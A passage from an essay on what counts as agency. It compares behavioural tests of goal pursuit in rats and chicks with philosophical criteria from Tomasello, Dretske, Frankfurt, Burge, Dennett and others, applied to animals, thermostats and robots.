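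Relaxing the requirement this way also lets in some unwanted cases. A sneeze that fails to clear the nose may bring on another sneeze, and Sperry's frogs would strike again at a lure they had missed. Through feedback between attempts, a failure can prolong behaviour, but an animal pursuing a goal should also try to correct the failure.

### Signs of a goal in behaviour

Researchers looking for goals in behaviour usually rely on some combination of four signs: the animal reaches the same end by different means, persists while the end is out of reach, stops when it succeeds, and changes what it does after a failure. Each sign has counterexamples when taken alone. The frog with rotated eyes persists, and a pupil stops shrinking once the light is dim enough. The goose stops pulling when her bill gets back to the nest, with or without the egg.

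Varied means are better evidence of goal pursuit, because a single fixed movement cannot produce them. Powers's rat, for example, pushes the lever down from whatever position it is in. But variety can also arise by accident. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) studied chicks that could see their cagemates through an obstacle but had to walk around it to reach them. They suggested that a chick could take the detour without understanding where its companions are. After several frustrated attempts to get through the obstacle, it might wander about and happen to reach the end of the barrier, where the calls and smells of the other chicks could lead it the rest of the way. The researchers therefore proposed testing what chicks do after the goal has disappeared from view.

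Correction after failure is the most demanding sign of goal pursuit, because the next attempt has to differ from the last in a way that brings the goal closer. A lizard does this when it misses a cricket and charges at the cricket's new position, although turning toward a visible insect is fairly simple.

An animal that shows all four signs passes a fairly loose test of goal pursuit, which establishes that the animal reliably brings about a certain result, but not why. Powers's rat certainly controls the lever, but it may press to get food or because the cage has become a cue for pressing. To find out which, an experimenter has to change something about the food.

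### Devaluation and changed contingencies

Psychologists of learning make two such changes. In outcome devaluation, they make the outcome less desirable and see whether the animal works less for it. In a contingency test, they change the relation between the action and the outcome and see whether the animal adjusts. An action that responds to both changes is outcome-sensitive. These psychologists also call it "goal-directed", in a stricter sense than Tomasello's, and the shared term has caused much confusion.

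*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports the basic devaluation experiment. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of pressing. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the control group.

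The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. Psychologists call this an extinction test. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. If pressing had still produced the food they now disliked, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing had unpleasant results. Instead, they had to combine their memory that pressing led to this food with what they had since learned, that the food was bad. A simple habit of pressing in that cage contains no information about the food, so it should have been equally strong in both groups.

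The difference in pressing came from which food the rats disliked, not from illness making them less active in general. Both groups had acquired an aversion, one to the earned food and the other to the free food. A later test, in which pressing again produced food, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

A later experiment shows how much an action's position in a sequence can matter. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After practicing with water as the reward, they had one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution. Immediately after that session, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats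 ill. The other eight received it six hours later, when they were unlikely to connect the illness with the sugar. During the sugar session, both groups had performed each action between about 5.5 and 7 times a minute.

In a 30-minute extinction test the next day, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. They seemed to want the sugar less but still took the first step toward it. Two days later, when they could earn sugar again, these rats soon cut down on both actions.

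A second experiment helped to explain this. All the rats became ill right after the sugar session, and before the extinction test half of them tasted the sugar again while the other half drank water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues infer that a rat must taste the sugar and find that it no longer likes it before this can affect an action further from the reward. The action closest to the reward changes without such experience, which they attribute to a Pavlovian process. Pavlovian learning connects a signal with a reward, as when a dog salivates at a bell, and does not require the animal to know what its action achieves.

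Devaluation results can therefore mislead in both directions. An animal that keeps working for a devalued food may not yet have learned that it dislikes the food, and an animal that slows down may do so for Pavlovian reasons. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, studied rats that had learned to approach and handle a lever because it signalled food, although touching the lever did not produce the food. Even this behaviour could be sensitive to devaluation, depending on the context in which the food lost its value.

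Contingency tests fill this gap by testing whether the animal registers the effect of its own action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual version, in which the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses a lever. Animals then press less, even though the food is as good as before. *The three principles of action* describes a harsher version, in which pressing the lever stops the food from coming. An animal that evaluates the consequences should stop pressing, while one that presses out of habit should keep pressing and lose the food.

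The same rat can pass the strict test early in training and fail it later. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams discovered this effect and later experiments repeatedly confirmed it. After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food loses its value, but after extensive training, devaluation no longer affects their pressing. The lever and the movement can stay the same throughout, so an observer could not tell from the pressing alone whether a rat would pass the test.

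### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger's own experiment, an unusual contingency test, avoids his objections to the earlier studies by leaving the animals intact and changing their surroundings. He tested 40 hungry cockerel chicks that were a few days old and had hardly walked anywhere. Each chick stood in a straight alley with a food cup it had learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved half as far as the chick for the 20 control chicks and twice as far for the 20 experimental chicks.

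This changes the feedback a chick gets from walking. In an ordinary alley, each centimetre a chick walks toward the cup shortens the distance by one centimetre. For the control chicks, it shortened the distance by half a centimetre, so they only had to walk further. For the experimental chicks, it lengthened the distance by one centimetre. A chick standing 7.6 centimetres from the cup could reach it only by walking 7.6 centimetres away from it, while the cup followed for 15.2 centimetres.

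Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, of up to one minute each. For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see around it moved with the cup.

| What moved with the chick | Half as far: successful trials | Twice as far: successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% | 35% |
| Cup and all visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The experimental chicks were not slow or apathetic, and some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger switched off the tracking, and every group then reached the stationary cup on at least 96 per cent of trials. A hundred trials in the reversed alley had not impaired ordinary walking toward food, and most of the chicks had not learned a dependable alternative in that time.

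Hershberger thought this confirmed Powers's theory. In his view, the chick controls what it sees. It can select the cup as what should grow larger in its field of view, and its leg movements follow automatically from the error. When the sign of the feedback changes, these movements increase the error. Dickinson and Balleine later used the same chicks as an example of behaviour that only appears to be goal-directed. If the chicks had approached the cup because they knew that approaching brings food within reach, they should have stopped once approaching put it out of reach.

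These two conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. A closed loop would be expected to produce a runaway chase when the feedback reverses, and an animal that cannot give up the chase is not acting on knowledge of its consequences. However, the result does not establish that the chick has a separate comparator or an explicit reference value, because a rule such as "walk toward the cup" would have produced the same behavior.

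There is independent evidence that chicks approach signals of food without having learned that approaching brings food. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) force-fed newly hatched chicks, so the birds had never walked up to food or pecked at it. They then lit a small key to signal food or water, and cancelled the reward whenever a chick responded to the signal (omission training). The chicks still approached the key and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but not when it signalled sand.

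Some of Hershberger's chicks did better than this suggests. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet. All but one of the chicks in that group learned at some stage to walk to the tape, and succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting point. Their performance then declined because they began to turn toward the cup before reaching the tape, and once they had turned, they chased it away. They seem to have failed more because they could not resist the visible food than because they did not know the solution, much as a young infant keeps hitting the transparent barrier in front of a toy.

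One chick whose entire surroundings moved with it, No. 3, faced the side wall with its neck stretched, so that it was not looking at the cup, and sidestepped until the glitter tape was straight ahead. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. When it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. This bird at least partly passes the strict test, because it had found a movement that worked and returned to it after failures. Another chick, No. 6, used a similar method until the cup had struck it several times and it became afraid. When it then tried to flee, the cup followed it because of the same reversal that kept hungry chicks from reaching the cup. A loop controlling distance would produce this change in behavior if its reference value changed from near to far, but a newly learned fear response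 explains it equally well.

### Where the loose and strict tests disagree

The table below applies both tests to the main cases. "Unknown" means that the evidence described so far is inconclusive.

| Behaviour | When results can affect action | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch reflex | During the movement | Fails: corrects errors, but by one fixed means | Does not apply: no learned outcome |
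| Goose's backward pull | Not during the pull | Fails: continues without the egg | Unknown |
| Strike of a frog with rotated eyes | Between strikes | Fails: repeats the same error | Fails: missing does not change the aim |
| Chameleon's tongue shot | Between shots | Passes if it aims afresh after a miss | Unknown |
| Chick walking to a food cup | During the movement | Passes in an ordinary alley | Mostly fails when approach drives food away |
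| Rat pressing a lever after moderate training | During and between presses | Passes | Passes |
| Rat pressing a lever after extensive training | During and between presses | Passes | Fails devaluation |

The chick and the extensively trained rat are "goal-directed" in one sense but not the other. Both reach an end flexibly enough to satisfy Tomasello's behavioural description, at least under ordinary conditions, but neither adjusts properly when the outcome, or its relation to the action, changes. Outcome sensitivity also comes in degrees and depends on circumstances. It can vary between two steps toward the same drink of sugar water, or between chicks in the same alley.

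Tomasello's first stage requires only the loose sense, since its definition doesn't require the agent to know what would happen if it acted differently. A theorist could instead reserve agency for outcome-sensitive action. The evidence would then have to come from devaluation and contingency experiments, including ones on fish and reptiles, and the same standard would apply to trained policies. Under this stricter definition, a rat pressing a lever would count as an agent after moderate training but not after enough further practice, even though it still corrects its movements, gets the lever down from any starting position and collects its food. It seems more accurate to say that the practised rat still pursues the goal of pressing the lever but no longer adjusts that goal to the value of the food.

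## What a thermostat lacks: flexibility, learning and action by the whole animal

Tomasello's loose sense of goal pursuit keeps the practised rat among the agents, but it seems to let in the thermostat too. The objection is a short argument:

1. Any system that pursues a goal by feedback control is an agent.
2. A thermostat pursues a goal, the set temperature, by feedback control.
3. Therefore a thermostat is an agent.

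Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, for example by denying that the set temperature is the thermostat's own goal. Ball (2023) makes a similar point about robots in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, arguing that programming gives a robot only "a kind of pseudo-agency" because the designer imposes the goal. Some theorists go further and require that a system's goals arise from keeping itself alive. Tomasello can't easily object on these grounds, because he allows evolution to supply an animal's goals and looks for agency in how the animal pursues them.

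The other option is to reject the first premise and add a further condition for agency. That condition should have some justification besides excluding thermostats.

### Flexibility across several goals

Tomasello proposes that what a thermostat lacks is flexibility. In his account, an agent attends to whatever bears on its goals and decides what to do in situations that are new to it. A thermostat senses only temperature, so it has no inputs to choose among. A lizard sees many things, most of them irrelevant to its goals, and which ones are relevant changes when a python appears.

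In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley describes two features of this sort of flexibility. The same perception can lead to different responses, depending on what the animal intends. The animal can also separate means from ends, so if one way of reaching a goal fails, it can try another. Hurley is writing about animals that act for reasons, a higher standard than Tomasello's first stage, but researchers can look for both features in simpler systems.

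Responding differently to the same perception is weak evidence of flexibility by itself. Many thermostats switch the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch constantly. At 20 degrees the heating may therefore be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, yet nobody considers these thermostats flexible. A better test is whether a system has several means to the same end. An ordinary thermostat has no other way to warm the room if the boiler fails.

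A robot vacuum cleaner is harder to exclude. It has to clean the floor and keep its battery charged. While the charge is high, it passes its charging dock without stopping. When the charge falls below a limit, it stops cleaning, drives to the dock, and later returns to clean the rest of the floor. It steers around a chair that was not there yesterday, and if a box blocks one route to the dock, a good model finds another. This behavior closely resembles the frilled lizard's response to the python. Each change of activity has the form of a go/no-go decision.

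Engineers wrote the robot's rules in advance, as Tomasello could object, but those rules did not specify where this chair would stand, just as evolution did not specify where this squirrel would find a place for its nut. A better objection is that the robot copes only with the kinds of novelty its designers foresaw. Some models avoid falling downstairs by checking that the floor reflects infrared light. A black carpet reflects very little, so such a robot turns back at the carpet's edge as if it had reached a stair, and it will do so every day unless it can learn. But animals have similar limits, as Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes show.

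Requiring flexibility thus excludes the thermostat but includes the robot. Tomasello may accept this, since self-driving cars are one of his models of agency. The greater difficulty is that flexibility comes in degrees. The climate controller of a large office building uses heaters, fans and vents to balance temperature, humidity and air quality. It has several goals and several means to each, and it deals with weather that nobody predicted. Few people would call it an agent, but it has the flexibility that was supposed to distinguish agents from thermostats.

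### Learning what a signal indicates

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that the missing ingredient was learning. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains, Dretske regarded action as behaviour that thought governs, and he wanted to say what this means without assuming a mind from the start. For a type of behaviour B to count as action, his theory sets three conditions:

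- The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

An instance of B is then an action if an R-state causes it through the learned connection. An agent is a system that performs actions.

Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state (R) when red pellets (E) are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some of them, finds them good to eat, and gradually learns to peck (B) whenever its visual system is in that state.

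The third condition is the most important. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have brought food reliably, and the connection between them would probably not have formed. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird in some sense believes there are pellets in front of it. This belief can be false, for instance when the bird sees a red bead.

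In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes just before its effect and is regularly followed by it. A structuring cause is what made the trigger have that effect. When the sight of a pellet makes a bird peck, the sight is the triggering cause and the bird's earlier meals are the structuring cause.

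In a thermostat, a drop in temperature turns on the heating. Many older models contain a strip of two metals that bends as it cools until it closes a switch. The manufacturer put the strip there because its shape indicates the temperature, so here too, what the strip indicates helps explain why it controls the heating. But that explanation depends on what the manufacturer knew, rather than on anything that happened to the thermostat itself.

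Dretske also wanted to exclude plants, and his example was the scarlet gilia, a North American wildflower. Paige and Whitham, in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia*, found that individual plants change from darker to lighter flowers during the season, at about the time the hummingbirds leave. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers, and plants that changed colour reproduced more successfully than those that didn't. Something inside the plant presumably correlates with the season and causes the change. But natural selection established that connection before the plant existed, so by Dretske's standard the plant does not act.

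The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why it should matter whether a connection comes from learning or from natural selection. Both preserve a connection because it has worked in the past, though natural selection takes many generations. If a bird's own trial and error can give an inner state a meaning, it is unclear why its ancestors' trial and error could not. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to do so, yet the behaviour plainly serves a purpose. Dretske accepted that, on his view, there are no innate beliefs.

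One reply to Dennett is that plants and thermostats would be agents if learning were not required. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it does assume that they are not agents, which is the point in dispute. He thinks a better defence of the learning requirement might start from the idea that an agent's behaviour should not depend wholly on the information that went into its original design. He grants that more would have to be said.

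Tomasello also requires independence, but of a different kind. Suppose a lizard hatches with a tendency to charge at small moving things. On its first hunt, it follows an inherited rule but has to look to find out where the cricket is. This is enough independence for Tomasello. Dretske requires the rule itself to come from the individual's experience, so for him the first hunt is not an action, although later ones may be.

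The learning requirement also allows some thermostats to count as agents. Suppose a thermostat has a motion sensor, and its owners turn the heating down whenever they go out. After a few weeks, the device lowers the heating by itself once the sensor has detected nothing for an hour. A quiet sensor correlates with an empty house, and the device learned the connection because of that correlation, so all three conditions hold. Now suppose a technician copies its settings into a new thermostat of the same model. The two devices respond identically to everything, but only the first has learned, so only the first is an agent on Dretske's theory. Dretske could accept this result, because he thinks a state's history determines its meaning. The result is harder to reconcile with Tomasello's view that agency depends on how behaviour is organized, since the two thermostats are organized the same way.

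Butlin also considers Dretske's theory too lenient, because it would count a program that has learned to label photographs as an agent. He would add the requirement that an agent choose its outputs for their later results. Dretske's conditions are easier to meet than the devaluation test. A rat that presses a lever out of long habit for food it no longer wants fails that test, but it meets Dretske's conditions, since it learned to press because the lever was a reliable guide to food.

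### Movements that belong to the whole animal

An animal's body contains many feedback loops, and most of them have little to do with what the animal does. A lizard charges at a cricket, but it would be odd to say that it narrows its pupils in the same sense. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out to explain this difference, which he described as the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*).

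Many philosophers had counted a movement as an action if an intention or a suitable desire caused it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's idea of guidance as an alternative to these causal theories. Frankfurt looked instead at what happens during the movement. He called a movement purposive if it adjusts to compensate for interference, which is roughly what a closed loop does. But he noticed that pupils also adjust in this way when the light changes, guided by a mechanism inside the person rather than by the person. He therefore defined an action as a purposive movement that the agent guides.

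Guidance does not require constant correction. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill without intervening because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in. Guidance also does not require human intelligence. Frankfurt held that a spider is doing something when it walks, but not when its legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them.

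Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, extended the idea to much simpler creatures. On his view, the most basic agency requires behaviour that serves the individual's needs and comes from the individual as a whole, through its capacity to coordinate its parts. It requires neither perception nor thought. A single-celled paramecium is active in this sense when it swims by beating its cilia. Digestion, growth and sweating also serve an organism's needs, but they are processes within it rather than behaviour of the whole organism. The philosopher Fermín Fulda similarly argues that agency does not presuppose cognition. He defines it as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer.

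Butlin points out that a heart can perform well or badly by the standard of its biological function without being an agent. Burge's condition explains this well. On Burge's view, the heart is not an agent because beating is done by a part of the animal and not by the whole. The same condition answers the worry about body temperature, because shivering and sweating can run in feedback loops without being anything the animal does.

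The requirement that the whole animal act is less help in excluding the thermostat, which is not part of an animal and switches the heating as a complete device. A homing missile also turns as a whole. Burge's account covers neither machine because he was writing about living things, and a critic will want a reason for that restriction.

Even among living things, it can be hard to say what the whole is. Ball describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s. In it, a neutrophil, a kind of white blood cell, chases a single bacterium on a zigzag course among red blood cells and finally engulfs it. The neutrophil is part of a human body, and the person does not guide the chase. But an amoeba hunts in much the same way, and if its hunting counts as primitive agency, the neutrophil's presumably does too. Burge could say that the cell acts and the person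 does not, but he would then have to explain why a cell inside a body can be an individual when a heart can't.

A related problem is that animals consist entirely of mechanisms. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* asks how movements caused by a mental state or some other inner item can count as movements by the whole agent. Frankfurt distinguishes guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it, but his distinction does not say which mechanisms together amount to the agent. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, approach agency through control and hierarchical structure. Powers's hierarchy of loops suggests a concrete version, in which a movement would belong to the whole animal if the highest loops could start, stop or redirect it. This fits Frankfurt's driver but is awkward for breathing, which Tomasello gives as an example of a reflex. A diver can hold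 her breath, so breathing would count as something she does even when she is paying no attention to it.

Competition between behaviours may be a better guide to whether a behaviour belongs to the whole animal. A lizard cannot hunt a cricket and run from a python at the same time, because each would use its whole body, so something in the animal has to settle which it does. Its heart beats and its stomach digests in either case. If a behaviour belongs to the whole animal when it uses the body that other goals also need, then the whole-animal condition is closely connected with Tomasello's flexibility. A thermostat fails both conditions because it has only one output, which serves only one goal. The robot vacuum cleaner meets both, since it can't clean the bedroom while it is on the dock in the hall.

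### The intentional stance

Dennett rejected the search for a hidden fact that makes something a real agent. He distinguished three ways to predict what an object will do. The physical stance is to predict from the object's physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance is to assume that it will do what it was built or evolved to do, as people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to "treat the object whose behavior is to be predicted as a rational agent", in Dennett's words, which Ball quotes. This means working out what the object ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

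Ball shows the advantage by imagining a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws are enough to predict where the cannonball will go. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but the easiest way to predict that it won't hit the ground is to assume it doesn't want to.

The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, though with little benefit. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so, and closes the switch. But the bending strip explains the same events just as simply. Bennett held that explanations in terms of wanting and thinking are justified only if they unite cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. A lizard that runs from a python, freezes under a hawk and climbs away from a dog may use a different mechanism each time,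 but the goal of avoiding predators unites the three cases.

This gives Tomasello's flexibility a purpose beyond excluding thermostats, because knowing a system's end helps an observer more when the system has more ways of reaching it. But flexibility doesn't yield a sharp boundary. Dennett remarked that one theorist's unifying concept may look to another like shorthand for a list of separate responses, and the sceptic about the lizard videos makes the same complaint.

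Dennett thought the content of a goal or a belief was often just as indefinite. He imagined an American vending machine, built to accept quarters, that someone moves to Panama. For years Panama's quarter-balboa was made from the same blanks as the American quarter, so the machine accepts it. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but it is correct if a Panamanian company chose the machine for that purpose, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dretske would agree about the machine, since its purposes come from its users. Dennett believed the same holds for animals and people, with natural selection in place of the owner, and that where two readings of a creature's state fit equally well, no further fact decides between them.

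Dennett argued that describing a lizard by its goals captures a real pattern, even if an observer knows enough not to need that description. A scientist who could compute every nerve impulse in the lizard could leave out its goals, but would then miss the pattern. The lizard would have reached safety by many different sequences of nerve impulses, and only a description that includes the goal shows what they share. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether the agency of organisms is real or a useful fiction. Dennett's position is somewhere in between, since he treats the patterns as real but finds them only by taking up the intentional stance.

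### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn the lack of a sharp line into a general thesis. Most of them work at the AI company Google DeepMind, on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings and, within that boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal.
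2. Whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior commitment about how to apply the condition. Together the commitments form a reference frame.
3. The choice of these commitments is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, whether a system has agency depends on an arbitrary choice of frame.

They support the second step condition by condition. On boundaries, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which for some activities is best regarded as part of the person. On the source of action, they contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. They then cite Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding agents in causal models gives a result that depends on which variables the modeller includes.

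Goals are even easier to attribute. Abel and colleagues observe that a rock rolling downhill could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of calling for 20 degrees. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer the rewards a system is pursuing from its behaviour. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so this reward fits whatever the system does. Behaviour alone therefore never determines the goal, and researchers have to add a principle such as a preference for simple explanations.

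The argument about adaptation applies most directly to the thermostat. A fixed rule that assigns one action to each input is adaptive in the sense that its output changes with the input, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes. Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer must decide which changes count before calling a system adaptive.

Even if each condition for agency depends on a frame, it does not follow that agency as a whole does, because two claims can each depend on a frame while their conjunction does not. Whether Ann is to the left of Ben depends on where the viewer stands, and so does whether she is to his right, but no viewer sees her on both sides of him at once. Similarly, the broken thermostat may have a goal in some frames, but its output never varies with the temperature, so it shows no adaptation, whichever changes an observer counts as adaptation. As long as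 the boundary and the inputs remain the same, it is not an agent in any frame.

The argument can be repaired for a particular system if there is one frame in which the system meets all the conditions and another in which it fails at least one. Such frames are easy to find for a working thermostat. They can share the same boundary, causal variables and goal, and differ only in what counts as adaptation. The thermostat is an agent if any response to the temperature counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.

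The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary has less support. Abel and colleagues show that several choices are possible, but that doesn't make them equally good. They ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one candidate. By that criterion, it is a poor choice to assign a rock the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock, because doing so predicts nothing that physics does not. Abel and colleagues also say that their argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame.

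The two frames for the thermostat are compatible. Everyone in the debate accepts that it responds to temperature and that it doesn't revise its rule. Similarly, a car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to a passing train, and both speeds are objective. The remaining question is which facts the word "agent" should mark, and people may have good reasons for their answers. Flexible pursuit of goals matters to Tomasello because he wants to explain how animals cope with situations that evolution could not have prepared them for. Dretske wants to explain how a belief can cause behaviour because of what it means, so learning is important to him.

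The table compares their criteria with those of Burge, Frankfurt and Dennett. Its entries apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that does not learn and a bird that has learned to eat red pellets.

| Case | Feedback control | Flexible across goals and situations (Tomasello) | Learned response to what a state indicates (Dretske) | Action by the whole individual (Burge, Frankfurt) | Worth predicting as an agent (Dennett) |
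|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No: one goal and one means | No, unless it learns from use | Works as a whole, but is not alive | Hardly: the mechanism is as simple |
| Homing missile | Yes | Partly: many paths, one goal | No: engineers set its responses | Moves as a whole, but is not alive | Yes, during a chase |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes, within limits | No | Moves as a whole, but is not alive | Yes |
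| Heart | Takes part in loops that control blood pressure | No | No | No: it is a part | No: its function predicts enough |
| Bird | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

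## Whether an agent's goals must arise from keeping itself alive

A thermostat does not need the room to stay warm to keep working. Many philosophers and biologists think it is not an agent for this reason, because its set point serves someone else. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, apply this reasoning to machines in general. They argue that organisms continually have to counteract their own decay, whereas any agency a machine seems to have reflects the agency of the people who made it.

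A system can be an agent even if it serves someone else. A sheepdog is an agent, although it herds sheep for a farmer and breeders shaped its tendency to herd. It also has goals that it would have without the farmer, such as eating and avoiding injury. Anyone who holds that an agent's goals must arise from keeping itself alive therefore has to explain what makes a goal a system's own.

### Three conditions for agency

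Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, offer an explanation based on self-maintenance. They start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. (For simple cases they use "goal" and "norm" interchangeably.) From this they derive three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
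- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by a norm of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to produce its own boundary. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also needed an observer to draw it, that observer would be an agent whose boundary needed another observer, and so on without end. If organisms do produce their own boundaries, those boundaries are less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest.

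Asymmetry is harder to define. It can't depend on who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting although the wind carries it. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move almost identically after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment:

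dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Q stands for all the conditions that shape how the system and its environment affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state changes in a way that depends on both. The third breaks the symmetry because, for a period T, the system's own state changes p, a part of Q. For example, a diver uses his muscles to leave the rock that was holding him up, and gravity then pulls him down.

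A thermostat seems to pass this condition, because it turns the heating of the room on and off. What it lacks is a boundary that it produces itself and a norm of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five other cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits it | No |
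| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How an organism is said to generate its own norms

A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds the network together. The parts wear out, and most of the reactions would stop without the others. The cell lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, using energy and materials from outside. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, regardless of what anyone wants. The cell can also fail to keep itself going, in a way that a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

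In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces this idea to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas to give a purposive reading of autopoiesis, the theory that living things are systems that produce themselves. Barrett also finds a troublesome ambiguity in how later writers define norms. One possible worry is that even if a cell will fall apart unless it takes up sugar, it does not follow that it *ought* to. Even so, the cell's needs provide a standard of success that does not depend on an observer, which the thermostat lacks.

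In slightly simplified form, the full definition is that a system is an agent, for a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if:

1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down outside the network.
2. It depends on certain conditions in its environment.
3. It alters the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of its processes.

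A candle flame plausibly meets the first two conditions. Its heat vaporizes wax, the vapour feeds the flame, and the rising air draws in oxygen. But the flame does nothing to find more wax when it runs out, whereas a bacterium can swim toward food. Barandiaran and colleagues describe agents as compensating for deviations from a norm, which comes close to feedback control of something the system depends on to exist. Their theory thus keeps the feedback loop and adds a condition on where its goal comes from.

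On this view, agency begins with simple living things. Tomasello's starting point would then be very late, because cells existed some three billion years before the first vertebrates. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to humans. But as Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the definition's three conditions do not require a system to be alive. The self-sustaining processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk considers whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, could meet the conditions.

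### Goals and control inside the system

Powers requires only that reference values come from within. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because its owner sets the temperature. But some thermostats that protect pipes from frost have a setting fixed at the factory, and that value is as much inside the device as an inherited one is inside an animal. Powers could exclude these thermostats by asking who put the value there, but an animal did not choose its inherited reference values either.

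Babcock and McShea leave self-maintenance out of their account. They think goal-directed behaviour is guided by something larger that surrounds the guided thing. A dung beetle leaves the dung pile in a straight line by following polarized light in the sky, and beetles lose their way when researchers block their view of the sky with shields. Agency, by contrast, depends on how much of the guidance comes from inside. A swimmer caught in a rip current has no agency over her movement away from the shore, but one who swims out to escape noisy children does, because her own wants direct her muscles. The more layers of internal direction a system has, the more agency it can have.

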